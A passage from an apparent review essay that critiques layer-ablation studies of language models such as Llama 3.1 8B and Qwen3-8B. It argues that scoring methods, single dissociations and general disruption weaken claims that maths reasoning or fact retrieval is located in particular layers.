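| MathQA (maths, multiple choice) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probability of the options | Early layers, with smaller losses into the middle | 0.06 |
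| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Written answer | Layers 6, 23 and 35, among others | Over 0.5 |

MathQA and GSM8K both consist of maths problems, but one drop in the last column is more than eight times the other. The tests differ in models and questions as well as scoring, but Song and colleagues provide direct evidence that scoring matters. They scored MMLU in three ways for the same two models. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter much when they compared the probabilities of the options or of their full text, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops when the models had to write their answers.

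The questions had not changed, so their subject matter cannot explain the new map. Song and colleagues attribute it to multi-step reasoning and long-range coherence. It could also arise because the model still encodes the answer but no longer outputs it in a form that the scoring program recognises. Reading a sample of the failed answers would show how often that happened.

Differences in scoring weaken the comparison between tasks. The retrieval and HellaSwag tests were scored by probability, while GSM8K was scored by written answers. An apparent difference between retrieval and reasoning may therefore be partly a difference between choosing an answer and writing one. A fair comparison would use one scoring method for every task.

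The evidence that retrieval sits in shallow layers has another weakness. Removing the first layers ruins nearly everything a language model does, including reasoning, so we should expect key lookup to fail too. Removing a single later layer rarely breaks lookup, but this could be because the other later layers compensate for it.

Two of the study's other results suggest that retrieval also relies on deeper layers. In LLaMA-1 7B, an older model, removing layer 8 or layer 10 also lowered lookup accuracy noticeably, and some attention heads in layer 8 mattered more than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, putting relevant evidence in the prompt made question answering more robust to the loss of middle and deep layers. This would be expected if those layers help recall facts, because the model no longer has to recall them. However, the evidence also raised the intact model's score, so it may simply have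 made the questions easier.

Reasoning did not consistently depend on deep layers either. With step-by-step prompting, Llama 3.1 8B's performance on GSM8K depended most on shallow and middle layers. The same was true of a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, although removing deep layers hurt its performance slightly less. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that such training spreads reasoning more evenly across layers. Nepal and colleagues tested a wider range of training methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that each base model's critical layers were the same in its descendants. Further training can apparently raise accuracy and add a little robustness without changing which layers are critical.

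In Qwen3-8B, removing a single attention head from layer 35 lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 0.6 for certain heads but had little effect for most others. In the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the largest drops were 0.03 at layer 12 and 0.008 at layer 30. A drop of 0.008 is about ten of GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test problems, and the worst of 32 heads will often show a drop that large by chance.

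### From a broken ability to its location

Nepal and colleagues make the strongest claim that an ability is located in particular layers. Removing layer 23 of Qwen2.5 7B, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, lowered accuracy on maths problems by 60–80%. Except for the first layers, which the models need to produce coherent text, removing a layer lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by at most 10–30%. They conclude that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers.

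The results support only the weaker conclusion that the models need those layers to solve maths problems. Suppose that in a toy model, layer 5 copies the numbers 3 and 4 to the last token, layer 6 adds them, and layer 7 turns the sum into a score for the token "7". Removing any of these layers ruins the answer, so a deletion test would identify all three as arithmetic layers, even though only layer 6 does the addition.

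Something like this probably happens in Llama. *All for One* (2025) describes a test on Llama 3 8B that left every layer running but stopped the last token from attending to earlier ones at a single layer. Blocking this attention at layer 15 caused a large drop in accuracy on every arithmetic task, and blocking it at layer 16 affected all but two. Layer 15 is therefore needed at least partly to carry the numbers to the last token. Very few of the 64 attention heads in these two layers seem to do this, since accuracy stayed at 95% with nearly 60 of them removed.

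Nepal and colleagues deleted attention and MLP steps separately, and their results fit this account. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, both deletions contributed to the damage, while in layer 18, deleting the MLP caused almost all of it. Perhaps layer 15 gathers the numbers and the MLP in layer 18 computes with them, but the two experiments used different models and tasks, and deleting an MLP cannot show what it computes.

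A layer can also be necessary for much more than the ability being tested. Layer 23 of Qwen2.5 7B seems specialised for maths when tested on maths, and for brackets when tested on coding. In Qwen3-8B, two of the three layers that Song and colleagues single out for reasoning are 6 and 35, but Garcia found that removing either one raises perplexity on ordinary text by more than 70%. Calling them reasoning layers is therefore misleading, because the model also needs them for ordinary text.

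The layers critical for arithmetic also sit at different depths in different models. Layer 23 is near the top of Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, while layers 15 and 18 are near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. Arithmetic could still have a fixed location within each model, since training could place the same function at different depths. But there is no standard depth across models, so an engineer can't know which layers to protect without testing the model.

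### Why one dissociation is not enough

The contrast between maths and trivia is a single dissociation, meaning that the damage hurts one task much more than another. This may happen simply because the more demanding task is more fragile. Suppose removing a layer lowers the reliability of every kind of step the model takes from 99% to 85%. Accuracy on a factual question that needs one step falls by 14 percentage points. Accuracy on a maths problem that needs eight steps falls from 92% to 27%, a loss of 65 points. This resembles the reported gap, even though the layer in the example has no specific role in maths.

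The scoring by Nepal and colleagues adds to the imbalance. They accepted a TriviaQA answer if the correct name appeared anywhere in the response, but a maths solution had to end with the right result. A model that became vaguer or wordier would lose more points on maths than on TriviaQA.

The difference in length cannot explain everything, because one-token arithmetic also suffers, and it doesn't explain why particular layers stand out sharply on maths but not on trivia. To look for a reason, Nepal and colleagues took the intact models, grouped the hidden states of the tokens in a long prompt at each layer, and compared the groups with those after the first layer. The groups changed most around the critical layers for maths and changed little for trivia. But they used only one prompt per task, and they acknowledge that the trivia prompt had less variety to begin with.

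Neuropsychologists faced with the same problem look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task A but spares task B, and a different injury does the opposite. For layers, the required result would look like this:

| | One-digit sums | Capitals of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A removed | Falls | Unchanged |
| Layer B removed | Unchanged | Falls |

If sums were just more fragile than capitals, any deletion that hurt capitals would also hurt sums, and the second row, where only capitals suffer, could not occur. Nepal and colleagues found no layer that was critical for facts, so they have the first row at best. Their failure to find one isn't evidence that facts have no location, because several layers might store or retrieve the same fact, so that removing one leaves the others able to supply it.

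The comparison also needs a control for general disruption. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes a control for removing weights, which involves also removing a random set and spreading the removals over many layers so that damage to one critical layer cannot produce the result. A single-layer test cannot spread the damage, but an experimenter could compare layer A with another layer whose removal raises perplexity by the same amount. If both removals hurt performance on sums equally, layer A has no special role in doing sums.

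Even a double dissociation would not prove that there are separate modules. Plaut and Shallice (1993), cited in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), showed that graded damage to a small network can produce one without them. The two tasks may use the same parts to different degrees.

Removing different sets of attention heads from a language model can cause distinct deficits even when the sets share many heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's stories resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Removing some sets produced broken grammar, as in Broca's aphasia, and removing others produced fluent text with little meaning, as in Wernicke's. The search reached its target in 38 of 42 combinations of model, story task and type of deficit.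 The large overlap between the sets is more surprising than this success rate, because the search was designed to find heads that would produce each deficit.

Showing that layer A calculates would require examining what enters and leaves it. Both numbers should be readable at the last token before the layer runs, and their sum only afterwards. Putting the layer's usual update back into the damaged model should restore the answer, and putting in its update from a different addition problem should change the answer to that problem's sum. A layer that only moves numbers between tokens would fail the first test, because at least one number would not yet have reached the last token.
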